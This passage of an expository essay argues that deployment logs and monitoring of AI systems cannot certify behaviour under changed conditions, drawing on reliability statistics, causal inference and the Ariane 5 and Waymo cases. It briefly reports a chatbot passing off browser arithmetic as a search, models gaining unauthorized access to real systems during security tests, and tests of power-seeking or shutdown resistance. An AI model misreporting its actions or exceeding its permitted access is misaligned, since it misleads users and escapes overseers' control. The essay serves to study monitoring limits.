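# Why monitoring a deployed AI system cannot certify its behavior under changed conditions

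## What a deployment log records and what certification would claim

Post-deployment monitoring means measuring how an AI system behaves in real use. The systems are mostly large language models, which produce text in reply to text, and the products that companies build around them. Before release, a developer tests a model in controlled settings, using prepared questions and staged scenarios. But the same model can give different answers to the same question. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a survey for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, therefore treats measurement after release as a necessary complement to testing.

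A deployment log is the stored record of a model's inputs, outputs and actions in real use, with any labels that someone adds later. Developers cite such logs as evidence of safety, and they have some reason to. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a logging system for hospital AI that collected 2,914,264 records in its New York deployment. Continuous monitoring there found failures that testing before release had missed, including predictions whose reliability varied with the workflow around the model.

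The difficulty starts when a developer uses the log of one deployment to vouch for another. Every log comes from particular operating conditions, meaning everything around the model that affects what it does or the consequences of what it does. These include the users, their prompts, the tools the model can use, its permissions, the oversight and the surrounding software. The source is the deployment that produced the log, and the target is the deployment someone wants to make a claim about.

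### How traffic becomes a rate

A monitoring pipeline samples conversations, labels each one, and reports the share that went wrong. Because nobody has the staff to read millions of conversations, the labels usually come from a classifier or from a second language model, called the grader, which follows written instructions on what counts as a failure.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, ran such a pipeline on 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chat service. They were looking for conversations that could leave people with false beliefs or lead them to act against their own values. A light model first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work, and a stronger model rated the rest on a four-step scale from none to severe. The most common severe problem was a potential to distort the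 user's picture of reality, for example by confirming a delusion. It appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300.

The team compared the grader with human raters and found that over 95% of its ratings were within one step of the human rating. On a four-step scale this is a lenient test, since a rating of "moderate" passes even when the human rating was "severe". The screen kept almost 90% of the conversations with a moderate or severe rating, so roughly a tenth of them never reached the grader.

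Grading errors matter more when the events being counted are rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. As a hypothetical example, suppose one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and the grader catches 90% of harmful conversations but wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000. In a million conversations, it would flag 90 harmful ones and about 1,000 harmless ones, so the raw rate would be about eleven times the true rate. Analysts can correct for this if they know the grader's error rates, but they measured those rates on a labelled sample, and the rates may differ under other conditions.

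The reported rate also depends on the unit counted. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of the users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.01% of messages do. The first figure is seven times the second, though both describe the same phenomenon. Cui (2026) notes in *The Statistical Compass*, a statistics textbook, that someone has already picked the unit, the inclusion rule and the denominator before a dataset reaches an analyst.

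### What never enters the count

A published rate may cover a much narrower population than the product's name suggests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations in a study that replayed old conversations through newer OpenAI models. The study excluded Temporary Chats, OpenAI's own staff, business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding product Codex, and the API, through which other companies' software calls the model. It also excluded every conversation with a file attached and every user who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. The paper states that its rates best describe the conversations that remained. Very few of those would come from professionals who upload documents at work.

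A deployment log can be missing records that were deleted or never kept. According to its developer documentation, OpenAI by default keeps abuse-monitoring logs of API traffic for up to 30 days, and approved customers can have their content excluded from them. Even for customers with zero data retention, OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, which it must report by law. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that operators include the logging and retention policy in the record, along with the scale and scope of use. A later reader could then at least see where the gaps are.

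A grader also finds only the failures that someone has described to it. With GPT-5.1, ChatGPT began using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, which Williams and colleagues call "calculator hacking". OpenAI was not tracking this behavior at first. A log can hold thousands of such cases and still yield a reported rate of zero because nobody has told the grader to look for them.

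Reviewing transcripts one at a time can also miss what happens after a conversation or across several. Sharma and colleagues examined each transcript separately, so they could rarely tell whether a person acted on the advice and later regretted it. They consider their count of actual harm a likely lower bound. OpenAI has described risks that become clear only over time, through signals spread over many messages, which a grader that judges one reply at a time can easily miss. Rao and colleagues list further gaps: operators often do not know who their users are or what they intend, they cannot see what other companies' applications do with a model's output, and the correct answers needed to check a model may arrive late or never.

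### Three claims about a rate

Suppose the pipeline nevertheless works well and returns a failure rate r. People then make one of three claims, and tend to switch between them without noticing.

"The rate was r" is a claim about the past. It describes how one grader, using one set of instructions, scored the traffic sampled between two dates. A good log can establish this claim well, and the margins of error usually published with such rates apply to it.

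"The rate will stay r here" is a forecast for the same deployment. It assumes that next month will resemble last month, which is often true. But OpenAI warned that its mental-health figures might change materially as its definitions, its methods and its users' behavior changed. Williams and colleagues found that the rate for a typical failure category varied more over a single model's lifetime than between successive models, though they note that updates to the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, complicate that comparison. A rate can also change without anyone noticing. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) describes a company that uses test scores to decide which updates to release. It measures real-world effects only for the updates it still tests in live experiments, and the link between scores and effects can weaken without that data showing it.

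"The rate will be below b there" is the only one of these claims that would certify behavior under changed conditions. To certify is to state, with a justified level of confidence, that a failure rate stays below a bound under named operating conditions. The difficulty is that "there" refers to conditions other than those in the log. Rao and colleagues relay a caution from the makers of Clio, the analysis tool that Sharma's team used, that patterns Clio finds in one AI system may not hold for another with different capabilities, applications and users. A safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, needs a claim about the new conditions whenever the stated use differs from the use in the log.

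### One assistant, five changes

Suppose a company's chat assistant has served the general public for a year. The assistant can only answer in text. The company has logged every conversation, a well-tested grader has labelled a large random sample, and about one conversation in a thousand contains seriously wrong advice. The company wants to offer the assistant to hospital pharmacists. If that goes well, it will let the assistant read patient records and enter changes to prescriptions. That would make the assistant an agent, a model that carries out tasks by operating other software.

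The user mix changes first. Pharmacists ask different questions from the public, in different proportions, and a change in proportions alone can change a rate substantially. Sharma and colleagues found a moderate or severe potential for harm in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of all traffic. A service whose users talked only about relationships would have a far higher rate than Claude.ai as a whole, even if the model answered each question exactly as before.

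Pharmacists will also type things that nobody typed before, such as chemotherapy protocols or dose tables that use one hospital's own abbreviations. This is a separate problem from a change in the mix of conversations, because an analyst can give more weight to kinds of conversation that were rare in the old log but not to kinds that never appeared in it.

The second step adds tools and permissions. A wrong dose that someone might disregard in a chat may reach a patient if it is entered in a live prescription. Tools also make new failures possible, such as using a browser to do arithmetic and passing that off as a search. The permissions in force may also differ from those people think they have granted. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic models gained unauthorized access to real systems during security tests after a misunderstanding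 with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet.

Oversight also changes. A member of the public reads each reply and decides what to do about it. A pharmacist may check every prescription change in the first month but approve batches of fifty with little scrutiny by the sixth. Automated oversight matters just as much. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra describes monitoring all outside use that involves tools for misaligned behavior, meaning conduct contrary to what the model's developers intend. A log from that service is evidence about the model and the monitor together, and much weaker evidence about the model alone.

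Lastly, the company will probably replace the model with a newer version before the pharmacists have used the current one for a year, and the log will then be a record of the old version.

In practice, these changes happen together. Opening the service to pharmacists changes the mix of users and brings in unfamiliar inputs. Turning the assistant into an agent changes its tools and its oversight, and the same release may well include a new model. If the failure rate doubles that week, nobody can tell from the before-and-after figures which change was responsible.

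### Observing and intervening

Suppose the company already sends risky-looking conversations to a human reviewer before the reply goes out. In the log, a harmful reply reaches the user in 2% of the reviewed conversations and in 0.1% of the others. This difference doesn't show that reviewers cause harm, since they get the riskier conversations. The log also doesn't show what would happen to those conversations without reviewers. Perhaps 10% would lead to a harmful reply, or perhaps still 2% because the reviewers catch nothing. To find out, the company could randomly choose which risky conversations skip review, in a test where no harmful reply reaches a real patient.

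The log in this example is observational data because the system ran as usual and nobody set the conditions on purpose. The random choice is an intervention because it sets one condition deliberately. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, write an intervention as do(x). In their models, a mechanism determines each variable's value, and do(x) replaces one variable's mechanism with a fixed value and leaves the others unchanged. So P(harm | no review), the rate among conversations that happened to go unreviewed, is 0.1%, but the log does not contain P(harm | do(no review)), which is the rate if the company abolished review and is a different quantity.

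Statisticians call a quantity identified when it takes the same value in every model consistent with the data and the stated assumptions. The harm rate without reviewers is not identified, because the 10% and 2% explanations fit the log equally well. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, find the same problem in logs where users pick their own language model, because people who like short answers may choose a terse model and also rate it kindly. In their setting, identification comes from a randomized experiment, and they write that without it identification is impossible however large the log. Sharma and colleagues found that potential harm seemed to rise after May 2025, around the release of two new Claude models, in conversations on which users had left feedback. They did not attribute the rise to the models, because the people leaving feedback might have changed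 too.

Using a deployment log to predict a system's behavior under changed conditions requires assumptions, and Pearl and Bareinboim point out that causal assumptions cannot be deduced from observational data.

Invariance is the assumption that a mechanism works the same way in source and target. The case for relying on logs is strong here, because the same model, given the same text, should reply the same way whether a pharmacist or a student typed it. Jin and Syrgkanis adopt a version of this assumption and call it natural for systems that respond only to their input. They also say that it fails in repeated or many-turn exchanges, where the user's hidden circumstances shape the model's later output. The assumption covers only the model's replies. It doesn't cover whether a pharmacist catches a wrong dose more often than a member of the public would, which is a second mechanism and needs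 its own assumption.

Overlap requires every situation that occurs in the target to occur often enough in the source. Some pharmacists surely used the public assistant, so there may be decent overlap for ordinary questions about doses. There is none for entering a prescription, and knowing that the model is unchanged does not help, because nobody has yet seen what it does with a prescription form.

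Developers rarely write such assumptions down. Pearl and Bareinboim say researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private", because readers tend to criticize explicit assumptions but see a list of threats as prudent.

### What more traffic can and cannot fix

The obvious remedy is to go on watching. Write p_S for the true failure rate in the source, p_T for the true rate in the target, and r for the rate that the company measured in its sample. If the company uses r as its estimate for the target, its error has two parts:

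r − p_T = (r − p_S) + (p_S − p_T)

The first part is sampling error, which shrinks with more data. With 10 failures in 10,000 conversations, a 95% interval for the source rate runs from about 0.5 to 1.8 per thousand. With 1,000 failures in a million conversations, the interval runs from about 0.94 to 1.06 per thousand. A hundred times as much data makes the interval about ten times narrower.

The second part does not depend on the size of the sample. If the pharmacists' true rate is 5 per thousand, the company's estimate is off by about 4 per thousand with either sample, and the larger sample gives a narrow interval around the wrong number. A larger sample doesn't reduce grading errors either, because a grader that misses a tenth of the failures will still miss a tenth of them in the next million conversations.

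Longer monitoring helps when it adds conditions that the log lacked. The New York hospital records showed a drop in performance during severe weather only because the monitoring had run long enough to include some storms. But if the public kept asking the chat assistant its usual questions for another year, that would add no prescriptions to the log.

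## What a long failure-free record proves

An operating record has several strengths as evidence. Users supply the inputs, so nobody has to guess what they will ask. The system runs with its actual tools and staff around it, and an assessor can count its failures without a theory of how it works inside. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that some products containing complex software have proved extremely reliable in service, such as the US Bell system's telephone switches, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. How much such a record proves depends on its length.

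### The rule of three

Suppose that a system fails with the same probability p on every use, and that the uses are independent, so that the outcome of one has no bearing on the next. The chance of getting through n uses without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the luckier a long clean run would have to be. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

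(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the bound is

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a perfect grader found no failures in 1.3 million conversations, about as many as Williams and colleagues replayed in their study of ChatGPT, the bound would be 3/1,300,000, or about 2.3 failures per million conversations. This certifies the source deployment in the sense defined earlier.

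An imperfect grader loosens the bound. If it catches only 90% of failures, a clean record bounds the rate of detectable failures at 2.3 per million, and so the rate of all failures at about 2.6 per million. If the grader's instructions omit a kind of failure, the clean record may give no bound on its rate.

The assumption that conversations are independent matters more. Suppose the 1.3 million conversations came from 100,000 people, and whether the model fails depends entirely on who is asking, because each person always brings the same sort of problem. The log then contains only 100,000 independent trials, and the bound becomes 30 per million users. Real traffic lies somewhere between this case and full independence, and an analyst has to find out where.

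### When a rare request becomes common

The figure of 2.3 per million is an average over the source's mix of requests. Suppose questions about chemotherapy doses make up 0.01% of the log, or 130 conversations. None of them contained a failure, so the rule of three applies to them too, but it gives an upper bound of 3/130, or about 2.3%. The log is therefore compatible with a model that gets one in 44 of these questions wrong.

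The 2.3% bound hardly matters in the source, because chemotherapy questions are so rare there. But if they made up half of the traffic in the target, perhaps a cancer ward, they alone could contribute up to half of 2.3%, or about 1.15%, to the failure rate. That is 5,000 times the original bound of 2.3 per million, even though the model is the same and the statistics are correct. To bring the bound for chemotherapy questions down to 2.3 per million, the company would need to log 1.3 million of them. At their old share of the traffic, that would take 13 billion conversations.

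The same sum can be written for any number of request types. Haensel, Adriano and colleagues (2020), in *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing*, use a version of it for self-driving cars that move to a new city. They divide driving situations into classes, estimate a failure probability for each class, and weight it by how often the class occurs:

estimated failure probability = Σ pᵢ × 1/(2 + tᵢ)

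Here pᵢ is the share of class i in current use and tᵢ is the number of tests the car has passed in that class. The fraction 1/(2 + tᵢ) is Laplace's rule of succession, an estimate of the failure rate that assumes no prior knowledge. It is lower than the rule of three's figure because it is a best guess rather than a cautious bound. For 130 conversations without a failure, it gives 0.76%. When the cars arrive in a new city, the system updates the shares based on what the fleet encounters and directs further tests to the classes that now carry the most risk.

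For a class with no tests (tᵢ = 0), the formula gives an estimate of one half, which is just the starting guess. The pharmacists' assistant is in that position when it begins to enter prescriptions.

### How much operation a very low rate needs

The rule of three also shows why engineers long doubted that operation alone could prove critical systems safe before release. Civil aviation commonly requires fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight would run for about ten billion hours, on average, before its first failure. That would take 1.14 million years with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel. Even then, one observed failure would not be enough,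 because it gives a very poor estimate of the failure rate.

Fixing faults as they appear does not remove the difficulty. Frequent faults appear early, so the remaining ones are rare and take longer and longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. A repair can also introduce a new fault of any size. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the only way to gain confidence that it has not done so seems to be to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure caused by the fix.

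Their paper also gives a formula for prediction. Suppose an observer starts with no useful belief about a program's failure rate and watches it run for a time t₀ without failure. The probability that it will run for a further time t without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore one half, and the chance of another 9,000 is one in ten. The observer must see a billion failure-free hours before the chance of another billion reaches one half. Under the same starting assumption, the observer can also be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/t₀, which is the rule of three.

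Kalra and Paddock applied this kind of reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation. Human drivers in the United States were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

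One objection is that a hundred cars is a tiny fleet. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Strigini, 2025) answers an exchange on a system-safety mailing list in which the software engineer Derek Jones noted that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. They would cover the 275 million in under six months. The objection is stronger for language models, which process billions of queries a day according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). A popular chat service can collect more uses in a day than an aircraft computer gets in years, though grading them may cost more than collecting them.

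Strigini replied that Kalra and Paddock had asked a different question. Aviation regulators know from statistics that most types of large airliner have had low accident rates. When they certify a new type, they have to judge whether it will also have a low rate or will be one of the rare types that kill many passengers before engineers correct the design. The record of a huge fleet can show which it was, but only after the public has borne the risk. A developer that wants to offer an existing assistant to hospitals has to make the same kind of judgment about its use there, however large its consumer log.

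In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back at the debate and denied ever meaning to set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can prove. Cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. As tests grew longer, other doubts became more important, such as whether the test equipment was sound and whether testers could trust the test oracle, which judges each output as right or wrong, as a grader does for a language model.

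All of these calculations assume that the system and its use stay the same. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) write that people speak loosely of a program's reliability when they mean its reliability in a particular environment. They add that engineers did not know how to measure the "stress" of one environment relative to another. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), the safety engineer Koopman writes that every software update, perhaps weekly, and every change in the surroundings may invalidate earlier driving experience. If a developer restarts the count after each weekly update, the bound never falls below what a week of traffic can support. Strigini agrees that the assumption of constancy is normally wrong, but he still finds the calculation useful because a claim that fails under the most favorable assumptions will also fail under less favorable ones.

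### Starting from what an assessor can defend

Developers already know something about a system before they release it, from test results, design reviews and experience with earlier versions. Bayesian statistics can combine this knowledge with the operating record. The assessor writes down a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates it as the record grows. But a full prior assigns a probability to every range of rates, and few assessors could justify all of those numbers.

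Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less of the assessor, who states only what the evidence supports. Of all the priors that fit those statements, the method uses the one that leads to the least favorable conclusion. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give an example in which an assessor is 75% confident that a safety system fails on no more than one demand in 100,000. The requirement is looser, at one in 10,000. Here θ denotes the 75% confidence, ε the stricter rate and b the required one.

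The worst prior then has a simple form. It places the whole 75% exactly at ε, the worst rate still consistent with the assessor's belief. It places the other 25% just above b, where the system breaks the requirement by so little that a clean record can hardly expose it. After n clean demands, the assessor's confidence that the system meets the requirement is at least

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]

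With these numbers, it takes about 20,500 failure-free demands to raise an assessor's confidence from 75% to 95%. The rule of three, which ignores prior knowledge, would require 30,000. An assessor who started at 50% would need about 32,700. The method thus takes earlier evidence into account and separates the confidence gained from the log from the confidence the assessor already had.

A conservative assessment may still be too optimistic if its statistical model is wrong, even if it uses the worst available prior. Salako and Muhammad (2025) stress in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that the worst prior depends on the data, the assessor's beliefs, the statistical model and the exact claim.

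#### Correlated tests

Salako and Zhao consider an assessor who suspects that outcomes come in clusters. Their model adds one unknown, the probability that one failure will be directly followed by another. When this exceeds the ordinary failure rate, failures bunch together, and so do successes.

If the assessor gives any weight to the possibility that outcomes cluster, a growing clean record first raises confidence that the system meets the requirement and then lowers it. A long run without failure begins to suggest that something is wrong with the test. The cases may all have been easy, or the oracle may be missing failures. In some scenarios, a few isolated failures leave the assessor more confident than none would, because a failure followed by a success shows that outcomes can change and that the oracle can detect a failure.

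Confidence does not fall in this way if the assessor has grounds to believe that the software may contain no faults, which is conceivable for a very simple reactor protection system. Even then, a longer clean record can raise confidence only up to a limit. With 70% confidence that the software has no faults and a 10% suspicion of clustering, the worst-case confidence never rises above about 87.5%. Nobody expects a language model to be free of faults, so this exception is little help to its developer. The developer would do better to check whether the conversations are varied, and to plant known failures in the log to see if the grader finds them.

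#### Coarse failure data

Many logs record that something failed but not how. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a driverless car's monitor, which either allows a planned maneuver or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by allowing a dangerous maneuver. They compare assessors who know which kind of failure occurred with assessors who know only that there was one.

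While the record is clean, every assessor needs the same number of successes to reach 95% confidence. After one failure, the number depends on whether the assessor knows the type of failure and which minimum failure rates they can defend. In one example, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions before it fails. An assessor who knows the type of failure, and can defend a tiny minimum rate for each of the two types, then needs about ten trillion more correct decisions to return to 95%. An assessor who doesn't know the type needs roughly a thousandth as many. If the assessor knows the type but can defend a minimum only for the two rates combined, no number of further successes is enough.

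This is because an assessor's belief that the monitor rarely fails overall allows a worst prior in which a good monitor almost never fails in one of the two ways. If a failure of that kind occurs, the hypothesis that the monitor is good loses nearly all its support. A log that records only "one failure" omits the type, so a cautious assessor has to run the calculation for every possible combination of types and keep the worst result. For language models, it is easier to record the type of each failure from the start, and the type matters because a wrong dose and a needless refusal have quite different implications for a hospital.

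#### Software that has changed

Salako and Muhammad restrict their results to the period between significant software updates or changes of environment. Extending the results across such a change requires another assumption. Salako and Zhao describe 2020 work by Littlewood and colleagues on two cases: a new system replaces an old one, or an old system moves to a new environment. The old record can support a claim about the new situation if there is evidence that the system's tendency to fail is "no worse" there than before. In the earlier notation, this assumption is p_T ≤ p_S.

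The assumption that the new failure rate is no higher than the old one limits the confidence that a log of old traffic can guarantee. Suppose the log leaves an assessor 95% confident that the old rate is below b and, having seen the log, the assessor is 90% confident that the assumption holds. The 5% and 10% doubts can add up, so the assessor is guaranteed only 85% confidence that the new rate is below b. More old traffic can push the 95% towards 100%, but the guarantee cannot pass 90%. A better old record also makes it harder to believe that the new system will match it.

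A claim that a changed system is no worse than the old one has to rest on knowledge of the change itself. Engineers in conventional fields often have this knowledge. Littlewood and Strigini describe designers who replace one weak part of a trusted machine, show by testing that the new part is better, and use a model of the whole machine to conclude that it has improved. "Proven in use" arguments for existing vehicle components also depend on how closely the new use resembles the old. For software, Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing measure of similarity between two products. A retrained language model is a particularly difficult case, because training can change behavior that the developer did not mean to change.

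A developer might instead cite a history of good releases. Littlewood and Strigini also apply Laplace's rule to this case. After n successes in n attempts, an observer who began with no opinion should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Five good releases in a row give 6/7, or about 86%. That is a reasonable basis for trying a sixth version under supervision, but it only weakly supports a claim about failures per million. They think even this estimate is probably optimistic, because the attempts are seldom as alike as the formula requires.

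### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

The methods described so far count each use as a success or a failure. Repeated answers from a language model can provide more information, because the model usually produces them partly at random. If someone submits the same query a thousand times, the model may refuse 998 times and give a harmful answer twice. A log with one answer per query would probably contain only a refusal.

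Jones and colleagues define a query's elicitation probability as the probability that the model's answer to it shows the unwanted behavior. This probability is very low for most queries, and much of the risk often comes from the few for which it is higher. As a deployment grows, it receives more queries, including some with higher elicitation probabilities than any before. The question is how fast the highest probability rises.

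The team converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p). According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, the score that one query in n exceeds increases linearly with log n for a broad class of distributions. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores in a small test set and extend it to larger n. With a thousand test queries, they can measure how scores rise from the top 1% to the top 0.1%, then use the line to predict the score at the top 0.001%, which a deployment of 100,000 queries would be expected to reach.

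They tested the method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. In most of these tests they measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes much less computation than sampling many answers. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability that any single query among 10,000 to 90,000 would produce the harmful answer. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. When they forecast several measures of misuse risk from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of forecasts were that close. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores. It also worked fairly well on less hostile inputs, in which system prompts set the model up as a business or medical assistant and multiple-choice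 questions tested whether it would seek power or resist shutdown.

This improves on the rule of three for a developer with a failure-free log. The developer can rerun the logged queries many times, find the ones that came close to failing, and estimate when to expect the first failure. Jones and colleagues also show that a failure can be likely even when no single query looks dangerous. If each of 100,000 queries has a one-in-100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one such answer is about 63%.

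The forecasts reach up to a thousand times more queries than the test set contained, but they extrapolate only in the number of queries. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and state that they did not study shifts between the two. They hope that past queries will represent future ones for many kinds of risk, but note that attackers adapt and that users take models into new settings. The line fitted to the public's questions does not describe the tail of pharmacists' questions. For forecasting failures on pharmacists' questions, a few hundred of them from a small trial would be a better starting point than a billion queries from the old service.

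### Two good records that met new conditions

On June 4, 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The inquiry board, chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions, traced the loss to software that had worked well on the previous rocket, Ariane 4. The software ran in the inertial reference system, which supplied the rocket's computer with data on its position and motion. One routine converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a format that could only hold values up to 32,767. Ariane 5 followed a different trajectory and built up horizontal velocity much faster, so the number became too large for the format and the unit shut down. Its backup, which ran the same software, had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier.

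The developers had considered this kind of error and protected four of the seven variables at risk. They left the other three unprotected, including this one, because they reasoned that physical limits or a wide safety margin would keep the values small. That was correct for Ariane 4. The routine served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off, but it was still running because of an old Ariane 4 requirement, and the engineers had thought it unwise to change software that had worked well unless there was a proven need. Nobody had tested the unit against the new trajectory. Every successful Ariane 4 flight was good evidence about how the software behaved on Ariane 4 trajectories, but a hundred more such flights would not have produced the value that caused the failure.

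By December 20, 2025, Waymo's taxis had driven more than 100 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Conditions changed that day when a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and a number of the cars stopped in the street and added to the congestion. Waymo explained afterwards that its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dead lights that day, but so many requests arrived together that a backlog formed and some cars had to wait for an answer.

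The cars had encountered dead traffic lights before and had a procedure for them. The procedure relied on requests to staff arriving a few at a time, as they do when a single light fails, but the power cut made them arrive together. Counting miles or crashes would not have revealed this weakness, because it concerned the staff supporting the cars and the result was a blocked street rather than a crash. Koopman's warning that safety involves more than a net failure rate applies here.

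Investigations like these can show that a system with a good record can still fail seriously under new conditions, and they can identify the mechanism. The evidence is particularly strong for Ariane 5 because the investigators reproduced the failure by running the software in simulation with trajectory data from the actual flight. For San Francisco, the explanation is the company's own. Neither case shows how often such failures happen. People seldom investigate reused software unless it fails, so nobody knows how many other systems moved to new conditions without trouble.

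## Why the same logs fit models that behave differently elsewhere

The flight records of Ariane 4 were consistent with software that could convert any horizontal velocity and with software that failed above 32,767. The two would have behaved identically on Ariane 4's trajectories, so an observer could not have worked out which one was on board, however many flights they watched. Causal theory shows that this is normal. Any given log could have come from many possible systems that would behave differently under changed conditions. How much a reader can infer from the log about a new deployment depends on how many of those systems they can rule out.

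### Structural causal models

Theorists describe each possible system as a structural causal model. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) defines such a model as having a set V of variables of interest, a set U of hidden variables and a probability distribution over U. Each variable in V also has a function, or mechanism, that computes its value from hidden variables and other variables in V.

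Take the company that sends risky-looking conversations to a human reviewer. Let R record whether a reviewer sees the reply, H whether a harmful reply reaches the user, and U how dangerous the request is. The model is then

R = f_R(U)  and  H = f_H(R, U)

Each conversation draws a value of U, and the two functions then determine whether the conversation is reviewed and whether it causes harm. Repeating this over many conversations produces the log. Abolishing review is the intervention do(R = 0), which replaces f_R with the constant 0. The altered model gives the harm rate without reviewers.

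Judea Pearl, who developed this framework, sorts the questions such a model can answer into three layers: seeing (observing), doing (intervening) and imagining (what would have happened in a particular past case if something had been different). A deployment log provides data for the first layer, but a claim about changed conditions usually belongs to the second.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

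Elias Bareinboim, Juan Correa, Duligur Ibeling and Thomas Icard proved in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (2022) that for almost every structural causal model, some other model implies the same things about passive observation but different things about interventions. In these cases, observational data cannot settle every interventional question. The exceptions, where layer 2 (what a model implies about interventions) "collapses" to layer 1 (what it implies about passive observation), form a set of measure zero.

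A set with measure zero has no volume, but it need not be empty. A line drawn across a square has no area, so a dart thrown at random has zero probability of landing exactly on it, although the line exists. Similarly, a collapse with measure zero could still occur in principle, but it would require an exact coincidence. In the step from seeing to doing, collapse cannot occur even by coincidence. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) shows that without assumptions, an observational distribution never determines all the interventional ones. The exceptions arise at the next step, from doing to imagining, and one example is a model with no randomness.

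*The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) counts how many different sets of predictions about interventions can fit the same log. A system might have ten components, each either up or down. One is the root, and each of the others copies the state of one other component, its supplier. The log shows all ten up half the time and all ten down the other half, however the suppliers are arranged. There are 10⁹ possible arrangements, and each gives a different set of predictions about which components would go down if an engineer switched off any given one.

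The theorem concerns an observer who knows the log's distribution exactly but assumes nothing about how the system works. Its conclusion therefore does not come from a shortage of data. The theorem does not imply that a system will do worse in the target, or measure how far apart the fitting models are. Its volume does not measure plausibility, so a rival model may fit the log and still be far-fetched.

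Simulating the new conditions with a large neural network trained on the logs fails for the same reason. Xia and colleagues construct neural models that can represent any structural causal model exactly, then prove that the theorem still holds for them. Training on observational data finds one network that reproduces the logs, but many others reproduce them equally well and predict different effects of an intervention.

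### Predicting an agent from its record

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) apply this theory to an AI agent. They assume that the agent behaves as if guided by an internal structural causal model of the world, and that it takes whichever decision this model predicts will give the highest average utility Y, a score between 0 and 1. An observer sees the situations, decisions and results, but not the internal model.

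Their main assumption, called grounding, is that the internal model is right about the source. For every decision d, it gives the same distribution over the observed variables as the real environment does:

P̂_d(V) = P_d(V)

This might be reasonable for an agent trained by trial and error in the source. The observer also knows the consequences of every decision available to the agent, which is far more than most logs record. Any remaining uncertainty comes from the change in conditions.

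Suppose someone imposes a condition z. The agent is *weakly predictable* if the observer can rule out at least one decision because, under every internal model that fits the record, some alternative scores higher. It is *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all decisions but one. Weak predictability may be enough for safety if the excluded decision is the dangerous one.

Theorem 1 states when this is possible. In the simplest case, where the agent decides without further context, the observer can rule out decision d* if and only if some other decision d satisfies

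E_d[Y | z] · P_d(z) − ( E_d*[Y | z] · P_d*(z) + 1 − P_d*(z) ) > 0

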